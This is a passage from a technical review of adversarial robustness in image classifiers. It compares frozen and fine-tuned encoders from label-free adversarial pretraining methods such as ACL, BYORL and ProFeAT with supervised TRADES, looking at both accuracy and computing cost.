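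*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy rises with network and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked pictures also fool people. The current record is well below 90%, so supervised methods probably still have room to improve.

The label-free methods in this section were trained without synthetic images, so 58.04% is a fairer comparison for ProFeAT than 73.71%. None of them appears on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with a frozen encoder. The only entry from this line of work is a 2020 ensemble of three fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks, which ranks 71st with 51.56% robust accuracy.

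No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison with TRADES on frozen encoders. The closest studies make different comparisons. Ghofrani and Jamshidi use linear probes to compare label-free methods, and in some tests they average the features of several crops before classification, so their scores aren't directly comparable with ProFeAT's. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares self-supervised with supervised encoders under attack, but none of these encoders had adversarial training. It finds that an encoder's vulnerability on ImageNet largely carries over when a linear probe adapts it to another dataset.

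Recent supervised work has begun to use features from other models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds features from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as an extra training signal for supervised adversarial training. This raised clean and AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, adding more synthetic images still helped, in tests ranging from none to 50 million. The ImageNet models were encoders pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned adversarially with labels.

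## The same encoder, frozen and fine-tuned

Every encoder compared so far was frozen. A developer who has labels can also fine-tune the encoder, and doing so can change robust accuracy by more than the choice of pretraining method does.

For ACL, Jiang and colleagues used the same ResNet-18 encoder in three ways on CIFAR-10 and tried both of the method's sets of batch-normalisation parameters. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD, in per cent.

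| What the developer trains | Normalisation for attacked pictures | Normalisation for clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, on clean pictures | 79.76 / 30.31 | 91.02 / 0.20 |
| Linear layer, on attacked pictures | 74.22 / 44.22 | 82.63 / 0.28 |
| Whole network, on attacked pictures | 82.19 / 52.82 | 82.46 / 52.36 |

With the normalisation for attacked images, training the linear layer on such images raises robust accuracy by 14 points, and training the whole network on them raises it by almost 9 more.

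The two columns share all their convolutional weights. Switching to the other normalisation parameters raises the standard linear probe's clean accuracy by 11 points and removes nearly all its robustness. Adversarial training of the linear layer doesn't restore the robustness and leaves the two versions of the encoder 44 points apart. Adversarial full fine-tuning does restore it, and the two versions end up half a point apart.

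### Why a linear classifier inherits robustness

A short calculation explains the first two rows. A linear layer gives class $k$ the score $w_k^\top e(x) + b_k$, where $e(x)$ is the feature vector. The margin of the correct class $y$ over another class $j$ is the difference between their scores:

$$m_j(x) = (w_y - w_j)^\top e(x) + b_y - b_j.$$

The classifier is right as long as every margin is positive. When an attack changes the picture from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the biases cancel, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in the margin:

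$$|m_j(x+\delta) - m_j(x)| \;\le\; \|w_y - w_j\| \cdot \|e(x+\delta) - e(x)\|.$$

The first factor depends only on the linear layer and the second only on the encoder. If the product is smaller than the clean margin for every wrong class and every permitted δ, no attack can change the prediction. Multiplying all the weights and biases by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies both the margin and the product by ten.

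Suppose there are two features, two classes (cat and dog), and no biases. The difference between the two weight vectors is (3, 4), which has length 5. If a picture of a cat has the features (0.6, 0.5), its margin is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.8.

- If no attack can move the features by more than 0.5, the margin falls by at most 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. It stays at 1.3 or more, so the answer is safe.
- If an attack can move them by 1, the limit is 5, and the answer may change. A shift of (−0.6, −0.8) lowers the margin to −1.2, and the classifier answers "dog".
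- A shift of (−0.8, 0.6) also has length 1 but leaves the margin at 3.8, because it runs at right angles to (3, 4).

An adversarial linear probe can exploit the direction of the shift. Suppose that attacks can move the first feature by only 0.1 but the second by 1. With the weight difference (3, 4), an attack can lower the margin by 0.3 + 4 = 4.3, which is enough to change the answer. With (5, 0), which has the same length, the clean margin is only 3.0, but no attack can lower it by more than 0.5. Training on clean pictures favours (3, 4) because its clean margin is larger, while training on attacked pictures favours (5, 0). This agrees with the ACL results, in which the adversarial probe gained 14 points of robust accuracy and lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy.

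The same reasoning applies to the loss. The cross-entropy changes by at most √2 times the distance that the scores move, so an attack can raise the loss on a picture by at most

$$\sqrt{2}\;\|W\|\;\max_{\delta}\|e(x+\delta)-e(x)\|,$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the linear layer can stretch a vector. Nern, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a related bound for the average loss. The gap between attacked and clean loss is at most a constant, times the size of the weights, times the average of the largest feature shifts, plus a term for sampling error. They also give a condition on single pictures like the one above. Their results hold for any later classification task and any pretraining method. Computing the feature shift needs no labels, so a developer can estimate this part of the bound before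 choosing a task.

A small feature shift doesn't guarantee a good classifier, because an encoder that collapses to the same output for every input has no shift either. The bound limits only how far an attack can lower performance from its clean level.

For ACL with a standard linear probe on CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues report 30.31% accuracy under PGD, while Fan and colleagues report 42.87%. With an adversarial probe, their results are much closer, at 44.22% and 45.40%, so their encoders are probably similar. Many different probe weights can classify clean pictures almost equally well, and training on clean pictures doesn't favor those that avoid fragile features. Small choices, such as the learning rate or weight decay, may then determine how robust the standard probe is. This could partly explain the gap between the two papers, though neither team tested it.

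### Robust and ordinary encoders compared

If the feature shift is large in every useful direction, no linear layer can make the classifier robust. Gowal and colleagues tested this by training the linear layer in two ways on each of two encoders, one from BYORL and one from BYOL, which is the same method without attacks. The attacks in the table use the ℓ2 norm with a budget of 128/255, and accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10.

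| Encoder | Linear layer trained on | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYORL | attacked pictures | 93.01 | 77.61 |
| BYORL | clean pictures | 93.19 | 77.09 |
| BYOL | attacked pictures | 91.23 | 0.05 |
| BYOL | clean pictures | 94.76 | 0.00 |

Changing the encoder makes a difference of 77 points, compared with half a point for changing how the linear layer is trained. The test was strong because it combined several attacks, including three of the kinds used in AutoAttack. BYORL's score also benefits from 500,000 extra unlabelled images from the web.

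How the linear layer is trained matters somewhat more under the harder ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255. Training it on clean pictures instead of attacked ones lowered BYORL's robust accuracy from 52.75% to 50.94%. When Gowal and colleagues moved the CIFAR-10 encoder to CIFAR-100, the same change lowered robust accuracy from 14.82% to 12.21%, a loss of more than a sixth. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and all the labels, it lowered robust accuracy from 45.44% to 43.83%. With 1% of the labels, training on clean pictures did slightly better, at 31.99% against 31.57%.

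On CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues found that adversarially training the linear layer raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 1.6 points for AdvCL, 2.4 for a supervised encoder, 2.5 for ACL and 3.6 for RoCL. They take AdvCL's small gain as a sign that its features are already robust enough for an ordinary classifier.

### Larger classifiers on top

The bound above assumes a linear classifier. A second layer can amplify the feature shift before it reaches the final layer, and training on clean pictures doesn't penalize this. Addepalli and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a two-layer network, also trained on clean pictures. On CIFAR-100, with WideResNet-34-10, ProFeAT's clean accuracy rose from 61.05% to 63.81%, but its robust accuracy under the GAMA attack fell from 27.41% to 26.10%. DeACL's clean accuracy rose by 2.2 points and its robust accuracy fell by 2.6. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy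 also rose and robust accuracy also fell.

Freezing the encoder loses much more robust accuracy in a study where a much larger part of the network remains trainable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, pretrained the first three blocks of a ResNet-50 on attacked pictures, using three older label-free tasks. In Selfie, the network chooses the right patch to fill a gap in a picture. In the other two, it works out how far a picture has been rotated, or how to reorder the pieces of a jigsaw. They then froze these blocks and trained the rest of the network with labels. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, in per cent.

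| Adversarial pretraining task | Rest trained on clean pictures | Rest trained on attacked pictures | Whole network trained on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie | 6.30 | 37.65 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 18.22 | 45.10 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw | 2.68 | 32.59 | 0.00 |

The trainable part here includes a block of convolutional layers, so it can build fragile features from robust ones. Training it on adversarial images raised robust accuracy by 27 to 31 points, far more than it did for the linear layers on AdvCL or BYORL.

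Ordinary training of the whole network removed all the robustness, as it did for the supervised TRADES model that Addepalli and colleagues tested. It also had little benefit for clean accuracy, which ended between 93.06% and 94.79%, compared with 94.24% for a network trained normally from random weights.

The nearest-neighbour vote that Addepalli and colleagues tried has no trained weights. It had higher robust accuracy than the linear probe, but this doesn't show that it is a more robust classifier, because they designed the attacked pictures to fool a linear classifier and then showed the same pictures to the nearest-neighbour one. As they point out, an attack aimed at the vote itself would probably succeed more often. On CIFAR-10, DeACL scored 54.58% with the vote instead of 49.62% with the linear probe, and ProFeAT scored 55.77% instead of 52.24%. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 31.26%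 and 32.26%.

### Full fine-tuning narrows the differences

Adversarial full fine-tuning updates every weight using labelled adversarial images, so the final network depends less on the encoder it started from. Fan and colleagues measured the size of this effect in a comparison that used only ResNet-18 networks. The figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Pretraining | Standard probe, PGD | Standard probe, AutoAttack | Full fine-tuning, PGD | Full fine-tuning, AutoAttack |
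|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 44.40 | 42.22 | 49.89 | 46.19 |
| AP-DPE | 18.22 | 16.07 | 51.52 | 48.13 |
| RoCL | 39.54 | 28.38 | 51.35 | 47.88 |
| ACL | 42.87 | 39.13 | 52.82 | 49.27 |
| AdvCL | 50.45 | 42.57 | 52.77 | 49.77 |

Under AutoAttack, the four label-free methods differ in accuracy by up to 26.5 points when their encoders are frozen, but by at most 1.9 points after fine-tuning. AP-DPE is by far the worst when frozen but slightly better than RoCL after fine-tuning. The supervised encoder nearly matches the best label-free one when frozen but is the least accurate after fine-tuning. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, where the label-free methods range from 4.17% to 19.78% when frozen and from 22.38% to 24.72% after fine-tuning, while the supervised encoder rises from 19.53% to 21.61%.

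Fine-tuning raises AdvCL's robust accuracy by only 2.3 points under PGD, but by 7.2 points under AutoAttack. With frozen encoders, the difference between the PGD and AutoAttack scores ranges from 2 to 11 points. After fine-tuning, it is between 3.0 and 3.7 points for every method, including the supervised one. Adversarial training with labels apparently removes most of the extra gradient masking that AdvCL and RoCL acquire during pretraining.

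The supervised encoder may gain less because its second round of training repeats the first on the same images and labels, while a label-free encoder has learned from a different task. But this baseline is also weak, because the TRADES encoder in ProFeAT's comparison was more robust under AutoAttack even with a linear probe. Fan and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether pretraining would still help a stronger supervised training method.

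Fine-tuning can also change which encoder is more robust on a new dataset. Fan and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10. With a standard probe, ACL reached 25.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.26% for the supervised encoder. After full fine-tuning on STL-10, ACL reached 32.50% and the supervised encoder 33.10%. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-100, ACL led by 2.2 points with the probe but trailed by half a point after fine-tuning. AdvCL led the supervised encoder in all four tests, though by only 1.3 to 1.6 points after fine-tuning.

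Addepalli and colleagues ran a similar test with WideResNet-34-10, fine-tuning the whole network with TRADES for 25 epochs. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under GAMA, in per cent. The first dataset was used for pretraining and the second for fine-tuning. Caltech-101 contains photographs in 101 object classes and a background class.

| Datasets | Supervised | DeACL | ProFeAT |
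|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then STL-10 | 64.58 / 32.78 | 61.65 / 28.34 | 74.12 / 36.04 |
| CIFAR-100, then STL-10 | 64.22 / 31.01 | 60.89 / 30.00 | 68.77 / 31.23 |
| CIFAR-10, then Caltech-101 | 62.46 / 39.40 | 62.65 / 39.18 | 66.11 / 42.12 |
| CIFAR-100, then Caltech-101 | 64.97 / 41.02 | 61.01 / 39.09 | 64.16 / 41.25 |

ProFeAT is the most robust in every row, but its lead is clear only with encoders trained on CIFAR-10. With encoders trained on CIFAR-100, it beats the supervised encoder by just 0.2 points on both datasets. Its lead on STL-10 was much larger when the encoders were frozen, largely because the supervised encoder scored oddly low. Fine-tuning brought that score back to a normal level.

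Fine-tuning did not improve some of these networks. DeACL's CIFAR-10 encoder had 66.45% clean accuracy on STL-10 with a linear probe and 61.65% after fine-tuning, while its robust accuracy stayed at about 28%. The supervised encoder from CIFAR-10 also lost clean accuracy. The same 25-epoch recipe evidently suited some encoders better than others, which may explain part of ProFeAT's lead.

### What pretraining adds to TRADES

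Jiang and colleagues tested whether label-free pretraining improves on supervised adversarial training from random weights when every label is available. They fine-tuned with TRADES (β = 6) and changed only the starting weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD, in per cent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Starting weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 79.90 / 49.36 |
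| SimCLR, no attacks | 81.57 / 49.97 |
| Selfie, with attacks | 80.05 / 49.83 |
| ACL, both views attacked | 78.68 / 50.12 |
| ACL, one view attacked | 80.82 / 52.11 |
| ACL, a clean pair and an attacked pair | 82.19 / 52.82 |

The final version of ACL adds 3.5 points of robust accuracy and 2.3 of clean accuracy. Ordinary SimCLR adds only 0.6 points of robust accuracy, so attacks during pretraining seem to matter. But attacking both views without also training on a clean pair gives little more robustness than SimCLR and lower clean accuracy than a random start.

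On CIFAR-100, the same pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.07% to 28.33% and clean accuracy from 49.12% to 56.77%. This larger gain is plausible because each class has far fewer labelled pictures, so pretraining can contribute more. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, robust accuracy rose less, from 55.46% to 56.72%. The larger network starts from a better baseline, and Jiang and colleagues report only one comparison for it. The pretraining used only the pictures in the labelled training set, so the gains come from using them differently.

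Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test with ResNet-50 and came to a different conclusion about attacks during pretraining. The baseline trained from random weights had 84.72% clean accuracy and 47.22% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The table gives the robust accuracy after adversarial full fine-tuning.

| Pretraining task | Without attacks | With attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie | 50.42 | 51.05 |
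| Rotation | 50.95 | 50.40 |
| Jigsaw | 50.94 | 49.61 |

Every form of pretraining helps by 2.4 to 3.8 points. But attacks during pretraining improve the final result for only one task, by 0.6 points, and make it worse for the other two. Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning provides most of the robustness, while robust pretraining mainly makes fine-tuning faster.

The two teams used different networks and pretraining tasks, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. They also chose their final models by different measures, Jiang and colleagues by the best robust accuracy on held-out pictures and Chen and colleagues by the best clean accuracy. Adversarial training often loses robustness late in a run while clean accuracy keeps rising. Chen and colleagues' baseline came from epoch 99 and their adversarially fine-tuned networks from epochs 45 to 60, so some of the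 apparent benefit of pretraining may come from stopping earlier.

Pretraining on more unlabelled pictures raised robust accuracy only slightly. When Chen and colleagues increased the pretraining set from 30,000 to 150,000 pictures, robust accuracy after full fine-tuning rose from 49.64% to 50.61%. With the pretrained blocks frozen and the rest trained on attacked pictures, it rose only from 30.00% to 30.24%.

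Their best result came from averaging the predictions of three fine-tuned networks, one for each task. This ensemble, the one listed on RobustBench, reached 54.64% accuracy under PGD. An ensemble of three networks trained from random weights might also have beaten a single network, so we can't attribute the whole gain to pretraining.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a 2025 benchmark of robust fine-tuning, compares many publicly available networks as starting points. It finds that convolutional networks pretrained with labels on large datasets often give the best results. The networks it compares also differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, so the benchmark can help in choosing a network but does not isolate the effect of labels.

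### Self-supervision during adversarial training

A developer can also skip the separate pretraining stage and add a label-free task to supervised adversarial training. Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, gave a ResNet-18 two final layers, one to name the class and another to tell how far someone had rotated the picture. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 20-step PGD, in three versions:

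- With attacks only on the pictures for the class task, robust accuracy stayed almost the same, at 44.51% against 44.69% for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy rose from 85.46% to 86.59%.
- With attacks on both sets of pictures, but using only the class loss to find them, robust accuracy rose to 45.77%.
- With attacks that used both losses, robust accuracy rose to 48.11%, while clean accuracy fell to 84.61%.

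Replacing rotation with a jigsaw task gave 47.57% in the last version, so the benefit doesn't depend on rotation. Kucer and colleagues compare the method to training against several attackers at once.

Their results show that self-supervision during adversarial training improves robust accuracy, but that adding adversarial pretraining brings no further gain. The last sentence of their abstract is easy to misread as denying the first finding. Without the self-supervised rotation task, robust accuracy was 44.01% from random weights, 45.91% after adversarial pretraining with ℓ2 attacks and 43.70% after pretraining with ℓ∞ attacks. With the strongest version of the rotation task, the corresponding figures were 48.11%, 47.37% and 47.16%.

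This suggests that pretraining and the extra task provide much the same benefit, so a network that has one gains little from the other. The rotation task adds 3.4 points, about as much as ACL's pretraining adds to TRADES. But Kucer and colleagues tested only with PGD, and they pretrained with simple tasks like rotation, which helped a supervised network less than ACL did. Results can also vary between runs. Their two figures for plain adversarial training from random weights, 44.69% and 44.01%, differ by about 0.7 points, and SimCLR's gain in the tests by Jiang and colleagues was only 0.6 points.

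Chen and colleagues compared pretraining followed by fine-tuning with training on both tasks at once, using rotation prediction as the self-supervised task in each case. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning gave 2.0 points more clean accuracy but 0.7 points less robust accuracy under PGD. It was 1.0 to 6.5 points more accurate against 12 kinds of attack that neither network was trained on.

### The dispute over the fair protocol

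Addepalli and colleagues prefer the standard linear probe because full fine-tuning can obscure differences between encoders, and the evidence above supports this. Fine-tuning almost closed a gap of 26 points between label-free methods, and ACL reached nearly the same final score with and without robust features. The fine-tuning schedule can matter as much as the differences that remain between methods. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned ACL for longer and lowered the learning rate later, robust accuracy dropped by one point, which is more than half the range of the four label-free methods after fine-tuning.

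*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also prioritizes frozen encoders, as the fairer comparison. Its encoders had no adversarial training, and its scores average several kinds of attack, some much weaker than AutoAttack. With linear probes on a group of smaller datasets, attacks reduced average accuracy from 74.6% to 31.2% for the supervised encoder and from 80.5% to 40.3% for MoCo v3, the best self-supervised one. Fine-tuning considerably narrowed the difference between self-supervised and supervised encoders, as it did for adversarially trained encoders.

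The standard probe can also skew comparisons. The two published scores for ACL with a standard probe differ by more than 12 points. The probe also gives higher scores to encoders whose features a linear classifier can separate, which partly explains ProFeAT's lead over DeACL in clean accuracy. A frozen encoder may also have been through a kind of fine-tuning already, such as the final pseudo-label stage of DynACL++, which Addepalli and colleagues say could be added to other methods, including their own.

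An adversarial linear probe avoids some of these problems. It keeps the encoder frozen but lets the last layer learn to ignore fragile features, and for ACL it brought two conflicting results to within about a point of each other. Gowal and colleagues used it, with strong attacks, for their main results. It is probably the best of the three procedures for measuring how much robustness an encoder has learned without labels. But Fan and colleagues reported adversarial probes only under PGD, so nobody can yet rank their encoders this way under AutoAttack.

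A developer with one task and plenty of labels has good reason to choose full fine-tuning, because every ResNet-18 encoder in Fan and colleagues' comparison had higher robust accuracy when fully fine-tuned than when frozen. Freezing makes the most sense when one encoder has to serve many tasks. Each new task then needs only a small classifier, and the developer doesn't have to repeat adversarial training or store another full network.

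Fine-tuning for each task can also lower clean accuracy substantially. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) cite Gen-AF, a 2024 method for adversarially fine-tuning public encoders, which raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. These scores are hard to compare with the others here because the attacker in this work knows the public encoder but not the task, which makes the attack weaker than AutoAttack.

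Lei and colleagues propose adversarially fine-tuning once and reusing the result across tasks. Their system, ZePAD, combines two adversarially fine-tuned encoders with a third trained only on clean pictures from the developer's own data, and relies on whichever is more confident about a picture. With public encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 by 11 different methods, average clean accuracy was 93.57% on CIFAR-10, against 93.34% for the baseline, and 94.59% on SVHN, against 66.41%. The gain on SVHN probably comes from the third encoder, which learns from that dataset directly. ZePAD still requires training a new encoder on the developer's data, and it has to run three encoders instead of one.

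## Comparisons at equal computing cost

ACL pretrains its encoder adversarially for 1,000 epochs, about nine times as long as a typical TRADES run. Even if the two methods reached the same robust accuracy, TRADES would need far less computation.

### Counting passes through the network

Addepalli and colleagues measure training cost in passes. In one pass, every training picture goes forward through the network and a gradient comes back. Each attack step takes one pass, and updating the weights takes at least one more, so the cost is roughly

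$$\text{epochs} \times (\text{attack steps} + 1) \times \text{attacked views per picture}.$$

TRADES, with 110 epochs and ten attack steps, takes 110 × 11 = 1,210 passes. RoCL, with 1,000 epochs and five steps, takes 6,000. ACL attacks two views of every picture, so it takes 12,000. DeACL and ProFeAT need only 100 epochs of adversarial training, but they first need a teacher trained with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs without attacks.

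| Method | Adversarial training | Teacher | Total | Total counting every view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 110 × 11 | – | 1,210 | 1,320 |
| DeACL | 100 × 7 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 2,700 |
| ProFeAT | 100 × 8 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| RoCL | 1,000 × 6 | – | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| ACL | 1,000 × 12 | – | 12,000 | 14,000 |

The last column counts passes the same way for every method. TRADES and DeACL both update their weights using a clean and an attacked version of each picture, but the original count includes one pass for this in TRADES and two in DeACL. SimCLR sends two views of each picture through the network, so 1,000 epochs take 2,000 passes. ProFeAT's eighth pass per epoch also seems to come from the way passes were counted, because Addepalli and colleagues measured 51 seconds per epoch for both DeACL and ProFeAT with ResNet-18. The recount leaves out the teacher's forward passes during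 distillation, which need no gradient. By this measure, DeACL and ProFeAT take about twice as much computation as TRADES, instead of the 1.4 to 1.5 times in the original count.

Counting passes also leaves out the size of the network. One epoch of DeACL takes over nine times as much arithmetic with WideResNet-34-10 as with ResNet-18, though less than six times as long. The count leaves out memory too, and contrastive methods need a lot of it for their large batches. Most importantly, it leaves out tuning. Trying five settings for ACL's pretraining would take as much computation as fifty runs of TRADES.

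### Training time and robust accuracy

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, timed several methods on the same type of graphics card. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, TRADES took 5.5 hours and ACL took 42.8, nearly eight times as long, which is close to the ratio of their pass counts. AdvCL took 57.8 hours, 35% longer than ACL, although its pass count is only 8% higher. Its extra views and second attack probably account for much of the difference.

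The same paper has results for two fast supervised methods. Fast-AT uses a one-step attack, and Free-AT is the "free" adversarial training that Ghofrani and Jamshidi later used without labels. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Method | Hours | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT (supervised) | 0.4 | 86.20 | 41.04 |
| Free-AT (supervised) | 1.9 | 84.18 | 45.14 |
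| ACL | 42.8 | 78.87 | 39.19 |
| DynACL | 42.9 | 75.39 | 45.05 |
| AdvCL | 57.8 | 80.89 | 42.36 |

Fast-AT is more robust than ACL with about a hundredth of the training time. Free-AT matches DynACL's robustness in less than a twentieth of the time and is almost nine points more accurate on clean images. Only the label-free encoders use a standard linear probe, which may lower their scores by a few points. Even so, a developer who has all the labels and only one task can't justify contrastive pretraining with a frozen encoder as a way to save computing time.

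### Why TRADES can't simply train for longer

ACL's 12,000 passes take as much computation as about 1,090 epochs of TRADES, and ProFeAT's 1,800 take as much as about 164. But longer supervised training on the same pictures tends to make the network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this robust overfitting. The loss on attacked training pictures keeps falling, while the loss on attacked test pictures starts to rise, usually soon after the first large cut in the learning rate. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, in per cent, at the best point in training and at the end.

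| Dataset and budget | Best | End |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

These figures are for plain adversarial training. TRADES behaves the same way, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't help. One ran for 500 epochs and never matched the ordinary schedule's best result. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted.

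The simplest remedy is early stopping, in which the developer holds back some pictures, tests the network on them during training, and keeps the best version. When Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 pictures, the ResNet-18 they kept scored within 0.2 points of the best one from the whole run. Early stopping alone also brought plain adversarial training level with TRADES, whose published result depended on stopping early. Other common remedies, such as stronger weight decay or blending pairs of training pictures, added little or nothing to early stopping.

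Label-free pretraining seems less prone to overfitting, as DynACL's long training runs suggest. Gowal and colleagues saw no significant overfitting when they trained linear classifiers on frozen BYORL encoders, whereas their supervised networks needed early stopping. TRADES would therefore gain little from the extra epochs that ACL or BYORL uses, unless it also had more training images.

### Spending the budget on new pictures

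Of the additions Rice and colleagues tested, only a set of 500,000 pseudo-labelled images clearly beat early stopping alone. Combined with early stopping, these images raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.3% to 59.8%. This fits the theory that robustness needs more training examples than ordinary accuracy does.

Later work replaced images from the web with synthetic ones. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reports 60.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with images from a diffusion model, slightly above the 59.53% that a 2019 method achieved. Images from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, helped much less.

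*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) examines how the length of training affects robust overfitting when generated images are available. Its standard run lasts 400 epochs. If each epoch covers 50,000 images and the attack has ten steps, that comes to 4,400 passes, more than ProFeAT but much less than ACL. Part of the large gain from generated images on RobustBench therefore probably comes from extra computation, which those images make useful. The totals leave out the computation needed to train the generator and produce the images, and supervised training also needs a label for each generated image.

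### A rough comparison at equal cost

A fair test would fix the number of passes and choose the epochs, attack steps and network size separately for each method. Addepalli and colleagues report how much computation their methods use but don't equalise it, and Xu and colleagues don't train TRADES for as many hours as ACL. However, the ProFeAT experiments include teachers trained for fewer epochs, which allows a rough comparison. The results are percentages for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100.

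| ProFeAT's teacher | Passes (original count) | Passes (every view) | Clean | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | 900 | 900 | 49.37 | 20.86 |
| 200 epochs | 1,000 | 1,100 | 56.16 | 24.15 |
| 500 epochs | 1,300 | 1,700 | 59.62 | 26.75 |
| 1,000 epochs | 1,800 | 2,700 | 61.05 | 27.41 |

Whether ProFeAT or TRADES is more robust at equal computation depends on how one counts the teacher's two views. TRADES has about 60% clean accuracy in this setting and between 25.87% and 26.36% robust accuracy under GAMA. By the original count, ProFeAT with a 500-epoch teacher uses 7% more computation than TRADES and is slightly more robust. If every view is counted, the two methods use equal computation when the teacher trains for about 310 epochs. Linear interpolation between the neighbouring results gives ProFeAT about 25.1% robust accuracy at that length, roughly a percentage point below TRADES.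 The true figure may be slightly higher, because the gains shrink as the teacher trains for longer.

TRADES may also need less computation than the table of passes shows. It scored 25.77% under AutoAttack with five attack steps, compared with 25.72% in the main comparison, where the pass count is based on an assumed ten steps. If both TRADES networks trained for 110 epochs, using five steps reduced training from 1,210 passes to 660 without any loss of robustness. At 660 passes, TRADES uses less computation than ProFeAT with a 200-epoch teacher and is more robust.

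### How strong the pretraining attack must be

Attack steps account for most of the computation in adversarial pretraining, but using too few can ruin the encoder. Gowal and colleagues pretrained BYORL on CIFAR-10 with attacks of different lengths, using both ordinary PGD and AutoPGD, the version in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size automatically. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. The pass counts are calculated from BYORL's 1,000 epochs and two attacked views.

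| Attack steps | Passes | PGD | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,000 | 85.26 / 1.05 | – |
| 10 | 22,000 | 81.44 / 37.88 | 80.49 / 40.59 |
| 20 | 42,000 | 80.29 / 42.58 | 80.53 / 43.27 |
| 40 | 82,000 | 79.60 / 43.41 | 80.47 / 43.64 |
| 60 | 122,000 | – | 80.69 / 43.64 |

When trained with only five attack steps, the encoder ends up with almost no robustness. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking and conclude that label-free pretraining needs stronger attacks than supervised adversarial training does. For most experiments they used AutoPGD with 40 steps, which takes as much compute as 68 TRADES runs. Using 20 steps instead would have lowered robust accuracy by only 0.37 points.

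ACL, however, works with five steps. Step size might explain some of the difference between ACL and BYORL. ACL's steps of 2/255 add up to 10/255, enough to reach the edge of the perturbation budget from the clean image, while the BYORL paper gives no step size for its ordinary PGD attack. But even if BYORL's steps were too short to reach the edge, the encoder should have gained some robustness unless they were tiny.

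Contrastive methods can fail in the same way when the attack used in pretraining is even weaker. When Xu and colleagues pretrained ACL with a one-step attack, it reached 86.70% clean accuracy but 0.00% under AutoAttack with a standard probe. DynACL's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 1.02%. As with BYORL, clean accuracy rose as robustness disappeared. Pretraining was still slow, taking 21.7 hours with one attack step instead of five.

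The methods seem to differ in how weak a training attack they can tolerate. One step was enough for Fast-AT, although supervised one-step training can also collapse. Two steps were enough for DeACL and ProFeAT. ACL failed with one step but worked with five, and BYORL failed with five but worked with ten.

One possible explanation is that the methods differ in how far the network can move the target that the attack tries to push the network away from. Labels and frozen teachers don't change during training. ACL's target moves with the encoder, but the negatives limit how far it can drift. BYORL has no negatives, so its two networks may drift more easily towards features that mislead a weak attack. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differ in network, dataset and step size.

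### Sharing the cost over many tasks

Pretraining seems a better use of computing when one encoder serves many tasks. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, starting from ACL's weights, and reached 47.38% robust accuracy on held-out images after one epoch. Starting from random weights, the network needed 74 more epochs to reach the same accuracy. This gap depends on the training schedule, because robust accuracy tends to jump just after the first large cut in the learning rate. An earlier cut might have narrowed the gap.

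Let $P$ be the number of passes for pretraining, $S$ the number needed to train one task from random weights, and $F$ the number needed to adapt the encoder to one task. Pretraining saves computation once the number of tasks $N$ satisfies

$$P + NF < NS, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N > \frac{P}{S-F}.$$

If a developer stops training at 47.38%, each task takes 75 × 11 = 825 passes from random weights and 11 passes from ACL's weights. Starting from ACL's weights saves 814 passes per task, so the total saving exceeds ACL's own 12,000 passes at the 15th task.

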